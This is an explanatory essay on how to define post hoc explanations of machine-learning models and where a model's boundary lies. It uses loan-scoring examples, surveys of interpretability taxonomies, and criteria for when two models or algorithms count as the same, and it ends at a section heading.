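# What counts as a post hoc explanation, and where the boundaries of a machine-learning model lie

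## What is a post hoc explanation, and why does it matter where the model ends?

A post hoc explanation is usually understood as an account of a machine-learning model obtained by applying a further procedure to the model after training. Researchers contrast it with explanation built into the model, as when the whole model is a short formula that a person can read. Many of them hold that built-in explanations deserve more trust. Both the contrast and the ranking depend on a distinction between what belongs to the model and what has been added to it, and there is no settled view of where that boundary lies.

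A machine-learning model begins as a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the program on examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid, and adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. During inference, which comes after training, the program computes an output from a new input without changing the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or classification, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface.

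In everyday use, "model" means whatever training produces. That definition is adequate unless the model's boundary is in dispute, in which case two narrower terms help. The predictor is the part that computes the output somebody wants explained. Mathematically, it is a function *f* that maps an input *x*, such as the details of a loan application, to an output *y*, such as a credit score. The explainer is whatever procedure or component produces the explanation, whether inside or outside the model.

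Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and a single predictor has several. We can ask why this applicant got this score, what pattern the scores follow across all applicants, or why training on those past loans yielded this predictor and not a different one. Why people with heavy debts default is a separate question about borrowers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

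An explanation can also be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the prediction) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). One of their examples is an extra component trained on human-written reasons to generate explanations in prose. This training favours text that resembles a human explanation but does not guarantee that the text matches what the predictor computed. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the real basis of the prediction. That may be worse than having no explanation. Researchers cannot look up a large predictor's "reasoning process", so they measure faithfulness with indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding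 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the validity of those tests as an open problem.

### The standard division

Writers usually trace the division between transparency and post hoc explanation to Lipton (2016). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* sorts the ways of making models understandable by the question they answer, with transparency answering "How does the model work?" and post hoc explanations answering "What else can the model tell me?"

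Lipton describes three levels of transparency. At the first, a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. At the second, each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. At the third, the training algorithm is well understood, for instance because mathematicians can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Post hoc explanations include verbal reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of the pixels that most affect an output, and similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these others"). They may be informative even if they don't show how the model works. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He does not rank transparency and post hoc explanation, and he calls the division between them "not absolute".

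Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions in criminal justice, medicine or finance, developers should build interpretable models and stop explaining black boxes, which are predictors that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that their owners keep secret. Rudin's reason was that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, whereas an interpretable model provides its own explanation. Rudin also used the term "post hoc" more narrowly than Lipton had. Rudin describes the post hoc approach as creating a second model to explain the first, but Lipton also counts showing a doctor the most similar past tumours, which need not involve a second model.

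Textbooks and surveys still sort the field this way. *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, opens by distinguishing interpretability by design from post hoc interpretability. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, make "intrinsic vs post hoc" the first axis of their classification and find that most methods for analysing tissue images are post hoc. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect definitions from thirteen earlier works, including Lipton's and Rudin's, and contrast the paradigm of inherent interpretability with post hoc explanation.

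Sources disagree about where the boundaries lie. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the two kinds to Lipton and proposes a third for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to uncover the structure of the computation inside a trained network. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify much the same research as post hoc because it analyses an already trained network. The chapter *Methods Overview* itself acknowledges at the end that the lines are blurry.

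### Four ways to wire a loan scorer

Suppose a bank has a program that scores loan applications. The input *x* is a list of numbers: income, existing debt, late payments, and age of the oldest account. The output *y* is a score, and the bank refuses applicants whose score is below a threshold. A refused applicant wants a reason, *e*. Developers could design the program to give one in at least four ways.

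**Attached explainer.** The developers train the scorer and leave it alone. They then write another program, which runs the finished scorer on altered versions of the application and works out from the results which details mattered. In symbols:

$$y = f(x), \quad \text{then} \quad e = E(f, x)$$

The explainer *E* takes the function *f* itself as an input, because one score alone provides very little information. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the credit-scoring literature mostly studies two such explainers, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple formula to the scorer's outputs on applications close to the one in question. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it.

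*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a version of the Shapley procedure for credit refusals. It compares a refused applicant *x* with a reference applicant *r* who passed, grouping their details into six blocks. The procedure starts from the reference's application, replaces its blocks one at a time with those of the refused applicant, and records how far each replacement moves the score. It then averages each block's effect over every possible order of replacement. Six blocks allow 2⁶ = 64 mixed applications, few enough for a computer to score them all. The averages add up exactly to the gap between the two applicants' scores, and the block with the largest share of the disadvantage is the leading candidate for the reason. The exact sum does not establish that *r* was the right person to compare with, and a large share for a block of revolving-credit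 data does not show whether a high balance or a low limit was responsible.

**Side branch.** Here the developers train one network with two outputs. The early layers turn the application into a set of intermediate numbers, *h*. One part then computes the score from *h*, and another computes the reason from the same *h*:

$$h = t(x), \quad y = p(h), \quad e = q(h)$$

The two outputs are computed mostly from the same earlier steps, but the score does not depend on the reason. If *q* printed nonsense, each applicant's score would stay the same. Lipton discusses a similar design, a recommender that Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec built by training a predictor of ratings jointly with a model of the words in product reviews. The two models shared internal numbers, and the words were used to explain the ratings. Lipton lists this system among post hoc explanations even though its two parts were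 trained together.

**Bottleneck.** The program computes the explanation first and then computes the score from the explanation and nothing else:

$$e = q(x), \quad y = p(e)$$

For the loan scorer, *q* might turn the application into a few named ratings, such as "repayment record: poor" and "debt relative to income: high", and *p* would turn those ratings into a score. The best-known design of this type is the concept bottleneck model, which Gao and colleagues describe as an encoder from inputs to human-understandable concepts followed by a predictor from concepts to outputs. They note that the prediction can't use any information the chosen concepts fail to capture, and that accuracy is often lower as a result.

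**Readable model.** In this version the score is simply a sum. The program multiplies each detail of the application by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the explanation is the list of the terms in that sum:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad e = (w_1 x_1, \dots, w_n x_n)$$

Some real scoring models come close to this. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for training its credit models by logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve. Rudin reproduces a five-line points table for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within three years of release. Being between 18 and 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and each of the other three lines adds a point for a feature of the person's arrest record. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9 per cent and a total of 4 to 95.3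 per cent. A machine-learning algorithm chose both the lines and the points. But this readability depends on size, and Lipton observes that a weighted sum with enough inputs could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Most of the literature would call the attached explainer "post hoc" and the last two wirings, the bottleneck and the simple sum, "built-in", but the side branch is harder to classify. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also distinguish the bottleneck from the simple sum, because only the bottleneck takes deliberate extra design.

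### The one-file puzzle

Suppose a firm sells the loan scorer with the attached explainer. Customers of the first version receive two files, a scorer and an explainer, and run one after the other. For the second version an engineer packs both into a single file with a single function, which returns the score and the reason together:

$$F(x) = (f(x),\ E(f, x))$$

The firm now calls the product self-explaining in its brochure. But the computer performs the same arithmetic in the same order, and every applicant gets the same score and the same reason as before, so only the name seems to have changed.

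How code is divided into files doesn't settle where the model ends. If *f* and *E* are combined in one program, someone can still hold that the model is only the scorer *f* and that *E* is an addition to it, but they need a better reason than that *f* once had its own file. Similarly, an engineer could split the bottleneck scorer into two programs, one that writes the ratings to disk and one that reads them back and computes the score. Hardly anyone would conclude that the split had turned the ratings into a post hoc explanation.

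The brochure's position also has some merit, because the customer buys, runs and audits *F*, and *F* delivers reasons along with its scores. A fuel gauge is part of a car, even though another company made it and the engine runs without it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) say that one of two key properties of such networks is that they provide explanations simultaneously with predictions, whereas post hoc methods rely on a separate explainer. Bundling *E* into *F* comes close to this. They also require the explanation to rest on the network's internal representations, without an external explainer, but whether *E* is external to *F* is the question at issue. Gao and colleagues use a different test, which requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. *E* fails this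 test in both versions of the product, and so does the explaining part of the side branch, even though it was inside the network from the start of training.

Even with the readable model, someone still has to multiply out the terms and list them after the score exists, or at least alongside it. *Methods Overview* notes that subtracting each term's average over the data leaves $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, and that these results are Shapley values, which attached explainers commonly produce. For a scorer this simple, a built-in explanation and a post hoc one can therefore consist of the same numbers.

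The most immediate issue is trust. A loan officer who hears that a product explains itself will probably assume that the printed reason produced the score, and will rely on it when talking to the applicant. If built-in explanations have earned a better reputation than attached ones, a seller can benefit from that reputation by bundling an attached explainer with the model, which takes only an afternoon of engineering.

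Legal duties also depend on where the model ends. American lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and where a scoring system made the assessment, the official commentary requires those reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets this as requiring faithfulness to the decision model, so a lender has to know which computation counts as the decision model. Rudin suggested a stricter rule, under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. A firm could avoid this rule if it could turn its black box into an interpretable model just by repackaging it. Existing definitions offer little help. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened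 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found no clear, consistent line between an AI model and an AI system, although the European Union's AI Act gives the providers of each different obligations.

Research results also depend on how explanations are classified. Two laboratories that draw the model's boundary differently could use the same code and report opposite results about whether built-in explanations are more faithful than post hoc ones. Lipton asked in 2016 that every claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. Claims about post hoc explanations also need a specific definition, starting with what the explanation comes after.

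## After what does a post hoc explanation come?

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and researchers disagree about what "this" is. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that post hoc explainability and inherent interpretability have no formal definitions. Two papers gave formal definitions in 2026, but the same calculation can be post hoc under one and built-in under the other. Most writers define the term in half a sentence, and together their definitions contain five different ideas.

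### Five meanings of one term

Some writers take "post hoc" to mean after the model has produced its output. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls methods post hoc because they explain a black box "after it has been used". For example, the explainer runs after the loan scorer has refused somebody. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) makes the same distinction for explanations of single predictions. A self-explaining method uses information that the model produces while making the prediction, whereas a post hoc method performs an additional operation after the prediction.

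Others count from the end of training, and this is probably the most common usage. *Methods Overview* defines post hoc interpretability as using a method "after the model is trained". *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that all of them use "post hoc" for explaining a model after training. Under this definition, if a bank tests its finished scorer and reports that late payments matter most overall, the report is a post hoc explanation even if no applicant has received a decision yet.

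Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, add a condition about purpose. In their definition the model is "produced without regard for explanation", and the explanations are "created after model training". These two conditions can come apart, as a case from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, shows. To find out how much the word at position *i* mattered to a language model's output *y*, we can blank out the word, run the model again and subtract:

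$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for *y*, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with the word blanked out. For an ordinary model, they treat this subtraction as post hoc and unreliable, because its training included no such blanks and it can only extrapolate. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in blanked-out words, so they count the same subtraction as inherent. Yet in both cases the subtraction is done after training and after the output. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines post hoc as using analysis techniques on an existing model, which would cover both.

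Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, say that a post hoc method works by "building an additional explanatory model" that stands between the predictor and the people who want an explanation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, expresses the same idea in symbols. The model *h\** approximates a natural phenomenon *f*, and a post hoc method adds a second function *p\** that approximates *h\** in readable form. On this view, a method is post hoc because it adds a function, regardless of the order of events. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues disagree, and describe a post hoc method as usually an algorithm, such as one that computes a gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each input changes), and only sometimes an auxiliary model.

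Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, also define post hoc explainers as extra systems that reverse-engineer explanations from a black box's past inputs and outputs. That fits LIME reasonably well. But their examples include saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, and they say these work only on neural networks and other gradient-based models. Software normally computes a gradient from the weights inside the network, so a record of inputs and outputs would not be enough to produce a saliency map.

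In ordinary speech, "post hoc" can also describe an excuse made up after the fact, and this meaning has carried over into machine learning. Hatherley and colleagues report the charge that post hoc explanations are "mere rationalisations", which satisfy users without giving the real basis of an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise warns of "just-so stories" that happen to match a network's behaviour on part of the data. The field's vocabulary encourages this reading. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers use the name "rationalization" for methods that write an explanation in prose after a prediction. The survey calls this a misnomer because rationalizations in the dictionary sense can be false. Knowing that an explainer ran after the prediction is not enough to show that its explanation is an excuse.

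Writers often mix several of these meanings. Within a few lines, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes post hoc explanations as produced by separate models, as coming after the model's decision, and as leaving the model's architecture unchanged. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes them as "constructed after the fact by a separate mechanism". Mixing the meanings causes no problem when the example is LIME, which fits all of these descriptions. LIME is also a popular example in this literature, which may be why writers still mix them.

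### Why lateness cannot be the fault

Nearly every explanation comes after what it explains, as when investigators report on a crash. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) describe a structure that four philosophical accounts of explanation share: something to explain, something that explains it, and a process connecting the two. In one of their examples, a steel bearing moves on a flat table because somebody has brought a magnet close, and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. This explanation is sound if the law holds and the magnet was there, even if a physicist works it out a week later.

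The critics' arguments do not depend on timing either. Fleisher calls the main one the "rationalization objection" and traces it to two features of explainers such as LIME, which compute something very different from what the black box computes and sometimes predict a different output. A surrogate fitted before the applicant arrived would have both defects. But a year after refusing an applicant, a bank with a readable model could still print the exact weighted terms behind the refusal, provided it had kept the application and the weights.

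So anyone who distrusts an explanation because it is post hoc must have some other property in mind, usually that the explanation came from something other than the predictor.

### Ten taxonomies

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten published schemes for sorting explanation methods. Most of them divide intrinsic methods from post hoc ones, and Søgaard calls that division "inherently problematic". Søgaard's argument depends on a second division that most of the schemes use, between local and global methods. Usually "local" means explaining one prediction and "global" means explaining the whole model, but Søgaard defines the terms by how a method works. A method is global if it fits new parameters by minimizing an error over a sample of data, and local otherwise.

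A probe, for instance, is global. Researchers train this small classifier to detect a concept, such as self-employment, in a network's internal numbers. Input gradients are local because one applicant's data are enough to compute them.

"Post hoc" means different things for local and global methods. A local method runs after the network has produced its output, while a global method has its own training phase, separate from the network's. Søgaard calls these two meanings "post-inference" and "post-training" and therefore concludes that a scheme using both the local/global and the post hoc distinctions is, strictly speaking, inconsistent.

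"Inconsistent" may be too strong, because "post hoc" could always mean "after the thing being explained", which is an output in one case and a trained network in the other. But that definition makes the term trivial. Any explanation of something that already exists would qualify, including the bank's year-old list of weighted terms.

Søgaard's other objection is that training has no sharp end. Suppose a network is trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. A probe trained on the finished network is post hoc, and one trained with the network from the first epoch is close to a side branch. Søgaard asks about a probe trained with the network only during the last epoch. It would overlap with one hundredth of the training, and no principle determines how much overlap makes a method intrinsic.

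Søgaard's real example is TracIn, which estimates how much training examples influenced a model. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training. Someone with the checkpoints can do the calculation after training is over, but a customer who receives only the finished network cannot.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that post hoc methods have no influence on the predictions of the model they explain. For the probe, the right test may therefore be whether its training changed the network's predictions, rather than how long the two trained together. If the probe's errors never adjust the network's parameters, the network ends up as it would have without the probe, even after 100 shared epochs. If they do, one epoch is enough to change it. This test doesn't help with TracIn, which leaves the parameters alone but needs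 their history.

Developers also train many models in stages, so "after training" may not refer to a single moment. For example, Gao and colleagues include B-cos language models in their survey of intrinsic designs. To make one, developers take a language model that has finished its main training, replace some of its operations with ones that tie the output more closely to the evidence in the input, and train it further. The redesign therefore comes between two rounds of training.

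Søgaard also compared how the schemes classified particular methods. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and four of them were classified differently. This is a small sample, and not all the disagreement was about "post hoc". Most surveys called LIME local, for example, while one called it both local and global. Speith found similar disagreement over other labels. One paper in that review classes DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while another classes integrated gradients as working by perturbation and DeepLIFT as exploiting the network's structure. Speith nevertheless found that the papers used "post hoc" uniformly. The two reviews are compatible, because authors can agree on the wording of a definition and still disagree about how it applies to a method like TracIn.

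### Provenance

Sokol and Vogt propose looking at where the information in an explanation comes from (its provenance) rather than at the mechanism that generates the explanation. Their main example is a decision tree, a predictor that applies a series of tests to an input and gives its answer at an end point called a leaf.

Suppose a bank's decision tree first refuses applicants who missed more than two payments last year. It then refuses any remaining applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income and approves the others. An applicant with one missed payment and debts at 45 per cent of income ends at a refusal leaf. A separate program then compares that leaf with the adjacent one and prints, "With debts at 40 per cent of income or less, and everything else the same, you would have been approved."

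That sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the outcome. A different algorithm produced it after training and after the refusal, but it is true of the tree, as anyone can confirm by running the tree on the changed application. Sokol and Vogt describe counterfactuals in general as incomplete, and this one is incomplete because it doesn't help somebody with three missed payments.

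The same program would work on a tree with thousands of leaves, which nobody could take in as a whole. Sokol and Vogt point out that even a skilled person reading a transparent model reasons about it after the fact, and that a reliable algorithm could do the same job. If the person's reading of the tree counts as built-in interpretability, it's hard to see why the program's should not.

They call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from a transparent model and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it relies on a separate explanatory model, such as a surrogate, or describes the data in other terms. They also distinguish explainers by how much of the predictor they use. A program that reads the tree's leaves has access to its structure, whereas one that can only submit altered applications gets only the tree's answers. The second program might show that debts at 38 per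 cent would have passed without revealing that the threshold is 40. Its statement would still be true, because the answer came from the tree.

Provenance explains the distrust of surrogates better than timing does, but this account has two difficulties. Sokol and Vogt define endogenous explanations with transparent models in mind, so the gradient of a large neural network falls in between, because it involves no second model but the network is hardly transparent. They also say that endogenous explanations are guaranteed to be truthful, but people can still misinterpret them. In an experiment they cite, people who saw a picture of a decision tree tended to pick the feature in its first question as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

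### Six cases

The table applies the five meanings to six kinds of explanation. Four come from the loan-scoring designs described earlier, and for the readable model the explanation is its coefficients (the fixed weights in its sum). The other two are the tree counterfactual and the gradient of a neural network's score. The last column shows whether the explanation is an excuse, meaning a reason that played no part in producing the output.

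| Explanation | After the output? | After training? | Design made without regard to explanation? | By a separate model? | An excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients | No | Weights no, odds ratios yes | Usually no | No | No |
| Tree counterfactual | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
| Input gradients | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | No | Only if misread |
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Yes | Disputed |
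| Side branch | No | No | No | Depends where the model ends | Possibly |
| Bottleneck | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the bottleneck is built-in by every criterion. Gao and colleagues mention that developers may train its two halves one after the other, which could make it two models. But neither half imitates the other, and the explanation comes before the output, so "post hoc" would be an odd name for it.

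For regression coefficients, the answer depends on which numbers we read. Training produces the weights, so they are ready before anyone applies for a loan. In logistic regression, people often prefer odds ratios, which have to be computed from the weights. A weight of 0.7 on "number of late payments" becomes $e^{0.7} \approx 2$, meaning that each extra late payment roughly doubles the odds of default. *Methods Overview* lists logistic regression among models that are interpretable by design, but computing its odds ratios among post hoc methods.

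The design column includes the word "usually" because the answer depends on the developers' motives. A bank may choose regression because customers can follow it or because it is cheap to run, and the weights could be identical either way. Gradients raise a similar problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues object that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change when people normally care about the effect of a large one, and that the two match only if the network is close to linear over the range in question. Developers can train a network to be close to linear over that range. The gradient calculation would stay the same, but the design would now take explanation into account.

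The side branch and the tree counterfactual show most clearly why timing is a poor guide to trust. The score does not depend on the side branch's reason, even though the branch learned together with the predictor and can have its reason ready before the score. The counterfactual comes late by every measure of timing, yet it is true. Classifications of the side branch therefore conflict. Lipton listed a system of this kind as post hoc, whereas *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* counts a model as self-explanatory if its architecture includes a module that generates explanations.

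### Drop the term, fix it or complete it

Søgaard proposes dropping the intrinsic–post hoc division and sorting methods by the direction of computation. Forward methods use runs of the network from input to output, and backward methods use passes in the reverse direction, as training does to compute gradients. This avoids arguments about when training ended. But it puts LIME in the same class as reading a network's attention weights, which are the numbers it uses to weight parts of its input. LIME fits a surrogate, whereas attention weights are part of the predictor's own computation, and many people use "post hoc" to mark that difference. LIME is also hard to reconcile with Søgaard's definition of "local". Søgaard classifies LIME as a local method, but it fits a linear formula to the predictor's outputs, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of the fitting that makes a method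 global.

A second remedy is to choose one meaning and keep to it. This works well within a single paper if the meaning stays the same throughout. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, but they also count any analysis of a trained network as post hoc. These criteria conflict because in some of those analyses researchers alter an internal component and watch the output change, so that component is on the path too.

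Fixing one meaning of "post hoc explanation" for the whole literature would not repair arguments already made under other meanings. Hatherley and colleagues quote Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. That argument is about second models and doesn't apply to the tree counterfactual, which is true of the tree without being a copy of it. In reply, Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency masks. This is evidence that highlighting parts of an image can help doctors, but it doesn't show whether surrogates deserve trust. Both sides write about "post hoc explanations", but the argument and the evidence concern different things.

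The easiest remedy is to keep the term and always say what the explanation comes after. A LIME explanation comes after training and after the output. A side branch's explanation comes alongside the output, from a component trained with the predictor. This remedy takes one extra clause, works with older papers once a reader has found out which meaning they used, and makes it harder to apply a finding about one kind of explainer to another. It seems the best of the three, but it is incomplete, because timing does not show whether an explanation came from the predictor or from a surrogate. Writers would also have to state the source, for example that LIME's explanation comes from a surrogate and the tree counterfactual comes from the tree's own leaves. For the side branch, they would first have to decide whether the branch and the predictor are one model or two.

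## When are two models the same model?

Deciding whether a side branch and its predictor are one model or two requires a rule for counting models, which philosophers call an identity criterion. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example that two mathematical sets are the same if they have the same members. Machine learning has no agreed identity criterion for models.

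Suppose a bank trains a small neural network to score loan applications and runs it on a server. The bank then copies the network's file to a second server. On a third server, an engineer installs a version that stores the network's internal units in a different order, which doesn't change the scores. The next spring, the bank retrains the network on newer loans and runs the retrained network on a fourth server under the old name. How many models the bank has depends on what "model" means.

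| What "model" means | Two are the same model if | Models in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | They give the same output for every possible input | Two, since retraining changed some scores |
| Algorithm | They follow the same procedure | Disputed |
| Architecture and parameters | They have the same layout and the same numbers in the same places | Three |
| Running copy | They are one program running on one machine | Four |
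| Product | The bank maintains them as one scorer | One |

A file can be counted by its contents or by its copies. The first two servers hold the same file, byte for byte, but getting rid of it would mean deleting both copies.

### Testing for the same function

For many practical purposes, two models are the same if they compute the same function. If two scorers give every applicant the same score, the bank can swap one for the other without affecting any applicant. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that this criterion is much harder to apply than it looks, and that a model's identity is in general a convention and not a property.

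Two scorers have different functions if they score even one application differently, but no number of matching scores proves that the functions are the same, because the scorers may differ on an application nobody has tried. Neural networks are so flexible that, for any finite list of tests, some pair of networks will agree on every test and disagree elsewhere. Glukhov is particularly worried about systems bought from third parties, since somebody could alter a system so that it passes every known test but misbehaves on one chosen input. Ordinary software at least has a specification to test against, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from data.

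Comparing two loan scorers on every possible application is difficult partly because it would take too long. If incomes and debts are whole dollars up to a million, and there are 100 possible counts of late payments and 600 possible account ages in months, there are 6 × 10¹⁶ possible applications. A computer that compared the scorers on a million applications a second would need about 1,900 years.

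The "never" in this argument also holds only if the tester knows almost nothing except the outputs. If the bank knows that both scorers are weighted sums of four details plus a constant, it can check whether they are the same function with five well-chosen applications, because five numbers determine each function. Someone who can read the weights of two neural networks can sometimes prove that they have the same function without running either.

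### Ten hidden units in any order

The engineer's reordered version is such a case. Take a network with one layer of ten internal ("hidden") units:

$$y = c + \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Unit *j* multiplies the details of the application *x* by its weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ and passes the result through a fixed curve *g*. The number $v_j$ sets how much the unit adds to the score. If the engineer swaps units 3 and 7, moving all their weights with them, the sum has the same ten terms in a different order, so *y* stays the same for every *x*.

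There are ten choices for the first position, nine for the second, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. Unless two units are exactly alike, each ordering is a different list of parameters, and all of them compute one function. A network with two such layers can have each layer reordered separately, which gives about 13 trillion versions. (Computers round after each addition, so in practice the last digits of a score may vary with the order.)

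Glukhov lists other redundancies of this kind. Some parts of a network use its internal vectors only through their dot products, and rotating all of those vectors together doesn't change the dot products. Since the rotation can be by any angle, infinitely many sets of parameters give the same function. Even in principal component analysis, a much older method that summarizes data along a few main directions, the sign of each direction can be flipped without changing the solution.

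People who want to identify a model by its parameters therefore have to decide which differences to ignore. Glukhov calls such a decision a "gauge fix", a term from physics. For instance, the bank could always list hidden units in increasing order of $v_j$. The original and the reordered version would then become the same list of numbers, provided no two units had the same $v_j$.

Some organizations try to avoid the problem by controlling the training process with documented pipelines and audit trails, without addressing the identity of the trained model. Glukhov replies that they still need a rule for when two training runs have produced the same system, and for when a deviation amounts to a replacement rather than an update. Glukhov does not object to naming and comparing models, but proposes that anyone who calls two models the same should state in what sense they are the same and how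 much difference they will tolerate. For example, a version stored with less precise numbers to save memory might be the same model by its behaviour but a different one by its parameters.

That proposal is sound, but the argument for it does not fully support the paper's title, *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*. Whether two scorers agree on all 6 × 10¹⁶ applications is a fact, even if nobody will ever have time to check, and so is whether two files contain the same numbers. We choose by convention which of these facts to call "being the same model", but after that choice, the facts determine whether two models are the same.

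### Is there such a thing as the same algorithm?

Comparing models by their algorithms seems to offer a compromise between comparing their functions and comparing their parameters. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, explains why computer scientists want a standard between sameness of function and sameness of code. A fast method and an exhaustive search can return identical answers, so the first standard would count them as the same algorithm, while the second would count a program as a different algorithm if someone added a comment to it.

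Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition will capture what people mean when they call two algorithms the same. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 21 and 6, the modern version divides 21 by 6 and keeps the remainder, 3, then divides 6 by 3, finds no remainder, and returns 3. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 21 becomes 15, then 9, then 3, and 6 becomes 3. This version takes more steps but would suit a child who hasn't learned to divide. Most mathematicians still call both of them the Euclidean algorithm.

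They argue that the answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose a program *P* needs the output of another program *Q*. We can run *Q* once and store its output, which is fast but may take a lot of memory, or run *Q* again each time *P* needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. The difference between these two methods is an implementation detail when time and memory are plentiful, but it makes them different algorithms when either is scarce.

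Even one person with one purpose can have trouble judging sameness, because small changes can add up to a large one. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one element of a list as a pivot and separates the smaller elements from the larger ones. One variant uses the median of a sample as the first pivot. Increasing the sample slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but after enough increases the sample is the entire list, and finding its median is practically as hard as sorting it. Training a neural network produces a similar chain, since each step changes the weights only slightly, but thousands of steps turn random numbers into a loan scorer.

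*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) precisely defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program goes through. Under that definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged express the same algorithm. The criterion is usable, but it doesn't refute Blass and colleagues, who deny that any single criterion matches every reasonable use of "same algorithm".

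Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. The method considers rules for rewriting programs that are safe everywhere, meaning that a rule never changes what any program computes. To get from program *i* to program *j*, we apply a chain of such rules $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the distance is

$$d(i,j) = \min_{\text{chains}}\ \max_m\ K(s_m)$$

where $K(s_m)$ is the length of the shortest program that carries out rule $s_m$. A chain is thus rated by its most complicated step, however many steps it has. Swapping two hidden units takes only a short rule, so by this measure all 3,628,800 orderings of the bank's network would be close together.

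The measure also deals with the quicksort problem, though not everyone will like how. Small distances don't add up along a chain, so if each program is within distance 50 of the next, the first and last are also within 50 of each other. The rule "sample one more element" stays simple however often we repeat it, so the two ends of the quicksort chain come out close. Someone still has to choose the threshold of 50. Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate these distances even roughly, so the measure is more useful for understanding the problem than for checking a bank's software.

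The table lists this case as "disputed" because people can disagree about whether the weights are part of the algorithm. The retrained network performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order as the old one, with different numbers. An engineer designing a chip to run it could reasonably call that the same algorithm, but an applicant rejected only by the new version has good reason to count the weights as part of the algorithm.

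### Copies, conversations and products

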